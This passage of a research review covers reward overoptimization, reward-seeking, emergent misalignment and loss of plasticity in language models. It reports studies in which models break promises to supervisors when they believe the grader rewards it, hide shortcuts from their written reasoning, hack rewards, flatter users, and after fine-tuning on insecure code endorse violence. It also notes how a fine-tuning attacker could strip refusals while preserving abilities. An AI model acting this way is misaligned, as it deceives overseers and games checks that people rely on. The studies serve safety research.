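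Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly with √log M, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. Whether the same budget suits reinforcement learning, which changes the model, is untested.

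Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to the language model's current answers. Splitting a run of total length d into k equal parts, each with a new reward model, adds a term b·d·log k to the formula of Gao and colleagues. In the example above, four parts would raise the gold score at d = 7.4 from 1.48 to about 3.5. This assumes that a and b stay the same across parts, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the parts become very short.

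### Learning what the grader wants

A language model that can reason about its training can also earn reward by working out which answers the grader (the process that scores them) rewards and giving those, rather than by picking up a habit that happens to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and tests whether it grows with more reinforcement learning. The paper uses checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a run that trained its capabilities and included no safety training.

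A reward-seeking model and an honest one behave alike whenever the grader rewards honesty, so to tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what each model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 trials.

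| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A wider set of tests makes it less likely that the late checkpoint had simply absorbed the documents better. In 14 coding evaluations, Højmark and colleagues taught the models that different authorities preferred different coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the models increasingly chose the grader's preferred style over that of users or leadership. Their preference between two other authorities, such as users and a fictional European law, stayed roughly flat. However, the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could still have favored one side.

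*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, reports a similar result on a second honesty test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report. It also describes two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. This training raised the gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but changed it far less in Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

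The effect found in o3 may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to public checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect, though this was one person's course project.

Højmark and colleagues argue that reward-seeking may be hard to remove, though they did not try to train it away. Penalizing a reward-seeking model for lying might teach it only that this grader penalizes lies, and if the model already predicts the grader's preferences correctly, training has nothing to correct. If they are right, more reinforcement learning could leave the reward-seeking in place and produce honest behavior that changes as soon as the model's beliefs about the grader change.

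A model's written reasoning may not reveal the problem. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them. If developers penalized a model for describing shortcuts in its reasoning, for instance, it might keep taking them but stop describing them. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would then overestimate how much it had improved.

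### Which traits spread during training

Reward-seeking is one of many traits that reinforcement learning could make more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to describe how any of them spreads. If T is the average level of a trait in a model's answers, one training step changes it by

T(after) − T(before) = Cov(ω, s),

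where s is the level of the trait in a particular answer and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and a step makes flattering answers 1.4 times as likely and all others 0.9 times as likely. The covariance is 0.08, and the share of flattering answers rises to 28%.

The flattery can spread without earning the reward itself, as long as the answers that contain it tend to be the ones that training favors. If no answer contains the trait, the covariance between the trait and the reward is zero, and the training step can't spread it. The paper's toy simulation kept the rewards fixed and varied only which answers carried the trait. The reward rose identically in every run, but the trait's frequency changed differently, so a reward curve alone can't show a developer which traits are spreading.

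Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis from a toy model in which reward-seeking outcompetes other strategies if training is varied enough, even when it starts out very rare.

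An invented example shows why. Suppose a strategy's weight grows by 1% at each training step where it succeeds, and training lasts 500 steps. In a single environment, a shortcut specific to that environment and a general habit of pleasing the grader both grow about 145-fold, so if the general habit starts with one-fiftieth of the shortcut's weight, it ends with one-fiftieth. If the same steps are split evenly over ten environments, each with its own shortcut, each shortcut gets only 50 steps and grows about 1.6-fold. The general habit works in all ten, so it still grows about 145-fold and ends with more weight than any of the shortcuts.

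This bears on the advice to make safety training more varied. Huang and colleagues found that varied refusals last longer than narrow ones, but they varied the example answers used for SFT, which the model copied. Varying reinforcement learning environments strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded in all of them. That could be real caution about harmful requests or skill at satisfying graders, depending on how well the rewards distinguish the two.

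### Overoptimization and path dependence in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, examined DPO and two related methods. It measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset. The formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also described these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve. A common correction that discourages long answers did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

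DPO can also make preferred answers less likely along with rejected ones. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred answer drops by 2 and that of the rejected answer drops by 10. The margin between them grows by 8, which lowers the loss, but the preferred answer is only 14% as likely as before. In their work on sharpness-aware DPO, Luo and colleagues list reduced safety as a possible consequence.

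Perin and colleagues found that refusals lasted longer with more preference pairs. This is compatible with the risk of overoptimization because they added new pairs as well as training steps, and new pairs make the target more accurate. Overoptimization would be more likely in a run that kept training on the same 22,500 pairs.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tested whether the path of DPO training affects the resulting model. The study varied β, which multiplies the change in log-probabilities inside the DPO loss. On one path, Mistral-7B trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. On the other, it trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01, so it finished at the same β after twice as many steps. Each score below is the average log-probability margin in favor of the correct answer over five random seeds, and higher is better.

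| Test | 200 steps at 0.01 | 200 steps at 0.02, then 200 at 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format, such as valid JSON | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The longer route gave worse results on all three tests. Pollanen compares this to work hardening in metals and concludes that exposure to a high β does damage that lowering β afterward doesn't repair.

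It is less clear that β caused the damage. The two routes also differ in the number of steps, and a third route of 400 steps at β = 0.01 would have separated the effects of β and step count. In Pollanen's single-run comparison after 200 steps, the logic score was −0.02 with β = 0.02 and +0.04 with β = 0.01. This difference is much smaller than the one between the routes, which suggests that the extra steps may have mattered more. Pollanen also treats a larger β as stronger pressure, but in the usual derivation of DPO, a larger β keeps the model closer to its frozen copy.

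The tests also have only two to four questions each, and the scores are unstable. Resistance to false claims was +1.25 in the single run at 0.01 but averaged −0.75 over the five seeds at the same setting. On the logic test, a method that assumes less about the distribution of scores gave p = 0.0625, the lowest it can give with five pairs.

A cautious reading is that more DPO on the same model can reduce its abilities, and that 200 steps at a different setting don't bring them back. The second stage was further preference training and wasn't meant to restore those abilities. Training on logic problems might have restored the lost ability quickly.

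### Whether overoptimized behavior is easier to reverse

Overoptimized behavior is wrong on some inputs, while brittle behavior, as meant here, disappears under later training. A model can have either fault without the other. Suppose safety training against a flawed reward teaches a model to refuse every question about chemistry and to help with any fraud that a user describes politely. Both habits are mistakes, but they could survive a lot of fine-tuning. The formulas of Gao and colleagues describe how good a model's answers are at a given distance from the starting model, not how the model responds to later training on something else.

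The available evidence weakly suggests that the unwanted effects are durable. Pollanen's models did not recover within 200 steps, and Højmark and colleagues give a plausible reason why reward-seeking would resist correction. Overoptimization could also make refusals brittle. A reward that favors one style of refusal could make the model's refusals narrow and so quicker to disappear. This is a guess for reinforcement learning, because Huang and colleagues tested narrowness only with SFT.

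An experiment could test the link by combining the gold-model design with the fine-tuning attacks from the studies of refusals. Researchers would use a small proxy reward to train a model for safety, saving checkpoints before, at and after the peak of the gold score. They would train a second copy on the gold reward and save checkpoints at the same KL distances. They would then apply the same harmful and benign fine-tuning to every checkpoint, using several seeds and measuring the attack success rate at each step.

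The second copy is essential because checkpoints after the peak have also moved further from the starting model and received more training. If overoptimization makes refusals brittle, proxy-trained checkpoints beyond the peak should lose them in fewer steps than gold-trained checkpoints at the same distance from the starting model. If both lose them equally fast, the errors in the proxy reward don't affect durability.

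No published study appears to have done this. Højmark and colleagues used the closest design, putting early and late checkpoints of one reinforcement learning run through the same fine-tuning. But that run had no safety training to reverse, and the fine-tuning changed the models' beliefs about the grader without training directly against any behavior.

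## Overtraining on narrow data and emergent misalignment

The hypothesis that heavier safety training makes behavior brittle combines two claims, that longer training makes a behavior narrower and that narrow behavior is easier to reverse. Research on emergent misalignment is relevant to the first claim, although it trains models in bad behavior rather than good. A model trained on one specific fault, such as writing insecure code, sometimes starts to misbehave on subjects that never came up in that training. Researchers who followed the training step by step have mostly seen the misbehavior spread as training continued, whereas the hypothesis predicts that it would narrow.

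The models of Huang and colleagues are narrow in that they put most of their probability on one refusal sentence. In work on emergent misalignment, though, "narrow" describes the range of situations in which a behavior appears. A model that refused in every situation with the same stock sentence would be narrow in the first sense but broad in the second.

### From insecure code to broad misbehavior

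Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect from training on incorrect advice in several fields. Training on correct advice in those fields had no such effect.

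Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and compared a copy trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code.

| Test (higher is better) | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a deception test | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Alignment score on sentence completions | 90.4% | 77.0% |
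| Harmful requests refused | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The copy trained on insecure code still refused almost every harmful request, so its attack success rate would have looked fine.

The measured size of the effect depends heavily on the test. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked for interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 training sets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways.

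### When the misbehavior appears

Schreiber and Goldstein then tested 12 open models from four families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They used LoRA to train copies of each on about 5,400 examples of either secure or insecure code, for one epoch of roughly 40 steps. The copies completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship after training on secure code, and that it would threaten the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Another model scored the completions, and Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned only if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the copy trained on secure code.

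Most of the models showed no consistent effect. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three others did so with one of the two seeds. Model size correlated with the strength of the effect (r = 0.67), but the correlation depends on the few models above 200 billion parameters.

For each run that ended in misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint where the insecure copy was not significantly worse than the secure one, and measured how much of the coding fault the model had learned by then.

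| Model and run | Share of the coding fault learned | Last safe step, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 93.3% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 100.0% | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 75.1% | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 96.6% | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 87.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second seed | 100.0% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 98.5% | 36 |

Stopping at the safe checkpoint kept 93% of the task performance on average. OpenAI's fine-tuning service provides no intermediate checkpoints, so the GPT-4o experiment instead used a learning rate of 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

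A "safe" checkpoint may still have a small effect that the test could not detect. Schreiber and Goldstein also searched backward from the end of training and took the first checkpoint that passed, which favors later checkpoints in noisy runs. The two models that became misaligned with both seeds give firmer evidence, and their average is 91%.

The models described as "overtrained" in the title trained for only one epoch, so no example was repeated. They had trained on about 1,000 examples by step 8 and about 5,100 by step 40, so the extra training consisted of new examples of a fault they had mostly learned. Many passes over a small set might have a different effect.

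The order varied by subject. All 12 models became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice, and none had a safe checkpoint after step 4. This may partly reflect the trained fault itself, because many of the test sentences concern harm and human safety. Even with code, the model became less truthful in two runs before it had learned much of the task (5.9% in one and none in the other).

Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment during training on insecure code (r = −0.60), much as the heavily trained copies did in the experiments of Ji and colleagues. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because a model with a high score has more room to drop, and the correlation nearly disappeared (r = −0.15) once Schreiber and Goldstein subtracted the effect of training on secure code. They suspect that well-aligned models are more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

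### What an "evil" prompt brings back

Early stopping could prevent misalignment from forming, or it could leave a hidden tendency that the right prompt brings out. To find out which, Schreiber and Goldstein put hostile system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) in front of the test sentences. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model and prompt | Secure code | Insecure code, stopped early | Insecure code, fully trained |
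|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, "evil" | 36% | 45% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B, "malicious", "evil" or "insecure" | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

In DeepSeek, stopping early seems to have prevented most of the damage. The early-stopped copy was much closer to the secure copy than to the fully trained one, and on prompts that mentioned code, the secure copy gave misaligned answers more often (60–64%) than the early-stopped copy did (36–45%). In Qwen, the early-stopped copy behaved almost like the fully trained one, so the broad tendency toward misalignment was already present at a checkpoint that had looked safe. Each percentage comes from about 240 completions, so the margin of error is roughly six points. That is small enough to separate the two patterns, but two models are too few to tell which pattern is more common.

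### Why a general fault may be easier to learn than a narrow one

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found no clear gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned. In most of their runs, broad misalignment grew as the loss on the narrow data fell. They also trained one Qwen model on risky financial advice with 29 different learning-rate schedules, and none produced a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere.

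Soligo and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, propose that emergent misalignment occurs because a general misaligned solution is much easier to reach than a narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change in the weights lowers the loss a lot, and stable if disturbing the weights afterward raises the loss only a little.

An invented example shows how efficiency favors the general solution. Suppose a weight u affects advice on every subject, a weight v affects only financial advice, and training raises the log-odds of bad financial advice by 3u + v. The gradient for u is three times the gradient for v, so u moves three times as far, and each unit of u also raises the log-odds three times as much. Therefore u produces 90% of the change, and that part carries over to every other subject. A narrow solution that used v alone would need a weight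 change about three times as large for the same result.

The same example can reconcile the two studies. Suppose that before training, the log-odds of misbehaving are −2 on the trained task and −6 on other subjects, and that an "evil" prompt adds 3 on the other subjects.

| Rise in log-odds on the trained task | Fault on the trained task | Misbehavior elsewhere | Elsewhere, with the "evil" prompt |
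|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5% | 23% |
| 4 | 88% | 8% | 65% |
| 6 | 98% | 35% | 92% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 77% | 99% |

The underlying change is general from the first step, but it shows in other situations only when the trained fault is close to its maximum. A hostile prompt reveals it earlier, as it did in Qwen. More training made the misbehavior appear in more situations, but this does not show that the model learned a narrow rule first and broadened it later, because the rule may have been equally general throughout. DeepSeek fits this account less well, because the hostile prompt revealed little in the copy whose training was stopped early.

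The general solution probably does not affect all prompts equally. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model behaved on it, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehavior across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half even though the content stayed the same.

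Li and colleagues also compared the directions in activation space that correspond to misalignment in models trained on different data. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). There may be several kinds of broad misalignment, each appearing on prompts that resemble the data that produced it. If safety training works the same way, the form of its examples would limit how far the behavior spreads, regardless of how many examples there are.

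### Consistency training and four faults

Further training can also weaken one fault and strengthen another. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave models one of four faults: reward hacking (gaming the test instead of doing the task), emergent misalignment, reliance on accidental cues in the data, or sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer). They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, which rewards a model for agreeing with itself. The table shows the results for all seven methods together and for two separately. One is activation consistency training (ACT), which Gupta and colleagues also tested. The other, BCT, trains the model to give the answer it would have given without the misleading part of the prompt.

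| Fault | Runs in which it weakened, all methods | Average change, ACT | Average change, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Accidental cues | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that self-agreement reinforces stable habits and weakens unstable ones. Their sycophantic models followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways. A control partly supports this explanation. When the researchers trained models on one answer per prompt that the models had generated themselves, without selecting for consistency, reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points, but sycophancy did not rise. Reward hacking therefore fell at least partly because the models trained on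 their own answers, while sycophancy rose because of the selection.

The sycophancy result seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues, who found that ACT made models less likely to follow a user's wrong hint. The starting models explain much of the difference. Gupta and colleagues began with ordinary chat models, which mostly answer well when the prompt contains no hint. Africa and Mani began with models that were already sycophantic, so the answers the models copied were often sycophantic too. In Africa and Mani's Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base versions and hardly changed it in the chat-trained versions.

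Africa and Mani found that training had a side effect on refusals. The average score for complying with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. They did not vary the amount of training or test how easily its effects reverse.

### Whether good behavior broadens too

Safety training would broaden in the same way only if a general tendency to behave well were easier to learn than a collection of separate refusals, and if that tendency kept extending to more situations with more training. Good examples also have much less room to change a released chat model than bad examples do, because the model already behaves well on most subjects. That may be why correct advice produced no visible broad effect in OpenAI's experiments.

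OpenAI has since tested whether good behavior spreads. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with conversations about health, where they rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. Compared with ordinary training with the same amount of computation, this improved scores on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and the average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. For instance, the score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

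The reward seems to have mattered more than the conversations. In a version that covered many subjects, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and none of ten evaluations improved significantly. A student experiment at Harvard, *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, provides preliminary support using a different method. In it, fine-tuning on good answers about bioethics improved answers about environmental policy.

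Behavior that generalizes broadly may not last through further training. Misaligned models often return to good behavior after training on a few hundred good examples or fewer, although Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, traced much of the apparent speed in their own runs to differences in answer length. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested how well good behavior lasts by fine-tuning two models on bad medical advice, one that had been through the beneficial training and one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning.

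| Evaluation (scores from 0 to 1) | Drop without reinforcement learning | Drop after beneficial training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Emergent misalignment questions | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| General alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The beneficial training did little to stop the model from learning bad medical advice, but it greatly limited the spread to other subjects. This is evidence against the idea that more training makes good behavior brittle. A major limitation is that the comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that large amounts of reinforcement learning may entrench aligned behavior in general.

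They also tested only one dose, with the share of beneficial data fixed at 5%. They found that good behavior improved over the course of training, but did not put the intermediate checkpoints through the harmful fine-tuning. Testing checkpoints from both the beneficial run and the ordinary one this way would show whether good behavior spreads further and lasts longer as training continues. This experiment would also need a check on the reward, because a flawed reward could spread overoptimized habits just as widely.

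## Overtrained models, sensitivity and loss of plasticity

Two lines of research on very long training suggest opposite predictions about how easily an attacker could remove a model's refusals. One finds that the longer a model trains, the more a given change to its weights damages what it can already do, which is called high sensitivity. The other finds that long training makes a network slower to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. In adversarial fine-tuning, a model loses a refusal by learning to comply, so high sensitivity should speed up the change while loss of plasticity should slow it down.

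During benign fine-tuning, a model can be both slow to learn and sensitive to weight changes, and this combination would be bad for safety. A customer whose model learns a new task slowly will probably train for longer or raise the learning rate, and the larger weight change then does more damage to the model's already sensitive refusals.

### Longer pre-training and worse fine-tuned models

The main evidence for sensitivity is *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, in which Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pre-training of OLMo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three runs. One of their fine-tuning sets was Anthropic-HH, which Perin and colleagues used for DPO.

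Before fine-tuning, checkpoints with more pre-training always performed better. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored lower than the one at 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on a test of instruction following and about 2% on science questions. Its performance had dropped to the level of a checkpoint with half as much pre-training. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

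"Catastrophic overtraining" is a strong name for a loss of 2% to 3%, and the effect has limits. Models taught to answer questions about images kept improving on that task with more pre-training, although some of their general abilities suffered. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. The OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so later checkpoints had a lower learning rate as well as more training tokens.

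### Noise in the weights and a linear model

To remove that confound, Springer and colleagues pre-trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights and measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) on web text. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more the longer a model had trained, a trend they call progressive sensitivity. With more pre-training, perplexity after the noise first fell and then rose, because sensitivity eventually grew faster than the model improved. When they added more noise, the rise began after fewer tokens.

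Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. When the researchers tuned each model's learning rate for the new task, long pre-training eventually worsened web-text perplexity for four of six datasets and performance on the new task for two. A lower learning rate could delay the damage, but the model sometimes learned the new task less well.

They explain the trend with a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. Let σₙ be the size of the nth feature, d the width of the network and γ² the variance of the noise. In the ideal case, learning the nth feature changes the expected loss after noise by

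(2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ.

Learning the feature removes an error of σₙ², but it requires larger weights in both layers, which increase the error from noise by 2dγ²σₙ. Learning a feature smaller than 2dγ² therefore makes the disturbed network worse. In the invented example below, 2dγ² is 0.5 and the features have sizes 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.2. The table leaves out a small constant that is the same in every row.

| Features learned | Loss without noise | Damage from noise | Loss with noise |
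|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.20 | 0 | 5.20 |
| First | 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| First two | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| First three | 0.04 | 1.70 | 1.74 |
| All four | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The same network also becomes more sensitive overall to fine-tuning on a different task. Each feature changes independently during fine-tuning, so a network that has learned more features can lose more of them, but the features it learned first are no easier to overwrite than before. If refusing were one such feature, further training on other tasks would not make it more fragile. The linear model can therefore explain why fine-tuning harms a model's overall ability more after long training, but it gives little reason to expect any single behavior to become more brittle.

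### Tokens, learning rates and the switch to new data

Later work has confirmed the decline and questioned its cause. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, reproduced it in OLMo-1B with ordinary fine-tuning, then made the switch from pre-training to fine-tuning gradual. At the start, their loss was

(1 − α) × pre-training loss + α × fine-tuning loss,

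with α rising steadily from 0 to 1. With this change, performance held steady or improved with more pre-training, and the best result on one of the two datasets came from the final checkpoint. Mixing in a constant share of pre-training data also helped. At least part of the damage therefore comes from the abrupt change of data. An attacker could use the same method with public web text to preserve a model's abilities while removing its refusals.

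Watts, Li and colleagues also found that sensitivity grew with pre-training, in 60-million-parameter models (*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2026). Three of these researchers had worked on the original study, so this is a less independent confirmation. They use the same approximation as other work on sharpness, in which the rise in loss grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance the weights move.

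Long pre-training does not have to leave a model this sensitive. Pre-training with SAM, which looks for flat regions, reduced the curvature. After 60-million-parameter models were fine-tuned to the same loss on code, their pre-training loss had risen by 0.1 with SAM and by 0.5 without it. In an OLMo model already pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens, training on 50 billion more with SAM instead of the standard method led to 31% less forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics.

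Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the effect to the falling learning rate. Two of the models they examined, SmolLM 3B and Apertus 8B, were trained at a constant rate for most of pre-training before the rate was lowered. Estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, but Watts and colleagues varied the schedule directly and found that a shorter decay period reduced forgetting. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) removes the decay altogether, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

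A falling learning rate is unlikely to be the whole cause. All the small models in the original study ended training at a learning rate of zero, and those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. But a longer run on the same schedule also takes more steps at low rates, so the number of tokens and the time at low rates rose together.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) measured stability differently, by slightly disturbing a fine-tuning run and checking whether it ended in the same low-loss region as the undisturbed run. Longer pre-training made the two runs more likely to end in the same region in small vision models, but its effect in language models was inconsistent and sometimes the opposite.

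### The onset of plasticity loss

Loss of plasticity is a decline in how much a model can improve on new data with a fixed amount of training. It differs from forgetting, which is the loss of abilities the model already had. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found this decline in image classification and reinforcement learning. Standard networks trained on one task after another gradually became worse at learning, until they learned no better than a shallow network.

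Until June 2026, it was less clear whether this happens in language models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) then tested eight model sizes from 5 to 314 million parameters, excluding embeddings. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how fast its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

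Practice on other languages at first helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually learned it more slowly. Across the eight sizes, the turning point roughly followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters and T the number of 5-billion-token tasks. Doubling the size of a model delays the turning point by a factor of about 1.8, so larger models hold out for longer but for fewer tokens per parameter. The formula gives about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for one billion parameters and about 9 trillion tokens for 7 billion. Both lie outside the tested range, and the larger is 22 times the size of the biggest model in the experiment.

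Three small models that trained on all eight languages at once also lost plasticity, so abrupt changes of language were not the cause. The 27-million-parameter model did take longer to fall below its initial learning speed (475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion). Inactive units, growing weights, and attention heads that focused on too few or too many words often accompanied the loss, but none of them tracked it reliably.

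Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that their estimate for one billion parameters is close to the point where OLMo-1B began to decline, and they treat catastrophic overtraining as a form of plasticity loss. The two may be different, because a model's score after fine-tuning can fall when it learns less or forgets more. The random-noise test involved no learning, so plasticity loss can't explain that result.

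The loss of plasticity was also small, and the researchers had to smooth their curves to find the turning point because differences between languages often hid it. Larger models don't seem to get much protection from this loss either. Developers pre-trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, well beyond the turning point of 9 trillion that the formula predicts for a model of roughly that size. Yet its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B, quickly lost most of its refusals in the benign fine-tuning by Guo and colleagues. In the elasticity experiments, TinyLlama checkpoints beyond the predicted turning point for their size also lost good behavior faster, not more slowly.

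### Reinforcement learning after heavy supervised training

Plasticity loss was more pronounced in a post-training experiment. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same worked mathematics solutions, one for 2 epochs and the other for 32, at a constant learning rate. They then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning. This isolates the effect of repetition better than most of the refusal experiments do, because both copies saw the same distinct examples.

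| Measure | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT training loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy per token | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| Average score before reinforcement learning | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Average score after reinforcement learning | 17.0 | 14.9 |

(Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The scores are averages over eight tests, five of them in mathematics.)

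The heavily trained copy started slightly ahead but gained only 4.9 points, while the other gained 7.9. Its gradients during reinforcement learning were much larger, yet its weights moved less. This can happen with Adam, which was the optimizer in the SFT stage and is a common choice for reinforcement learning. Adam divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so a large gradient doesn't by itself produce a large step, and successive gradients that point in different directions mostly cancel. Liu and colleagues did not test whether this explains the smaller weight changes. They attribute the poor learning to overconfidence and a sharper loss landscape.

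Their remedy, which they call rejuvenation, has two parts. They first average the weights of the overtrained model with those of its base:

W_fused = α W_overtrained + (1 − α) W_base, with α = 0.5.

Then they found the small share of units that contributed most to the overconfident predictions and reset them to their values in the base model. Averaging alone raised the final score from 14.9 to 17.0, and adding the reset raised it to 17.5. But rejuvenation also discarded much of what the model had learned, since the model's score before reinforcement learning dropped from 10.0 to 5.4.

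On customer-service tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model, the recovery was less complete than the paper's text suggests. On the retail tasks, the rejuvenated model scored 77.0 after reinforcement learning, above the overtrained model's 70.3 but just below the moderately trained model's 78.3. On the airline tasks, the overtrained model scored highest, at 19.9, against 17.5 for the rejuvenated model and 16.1 for the moderately trained one.

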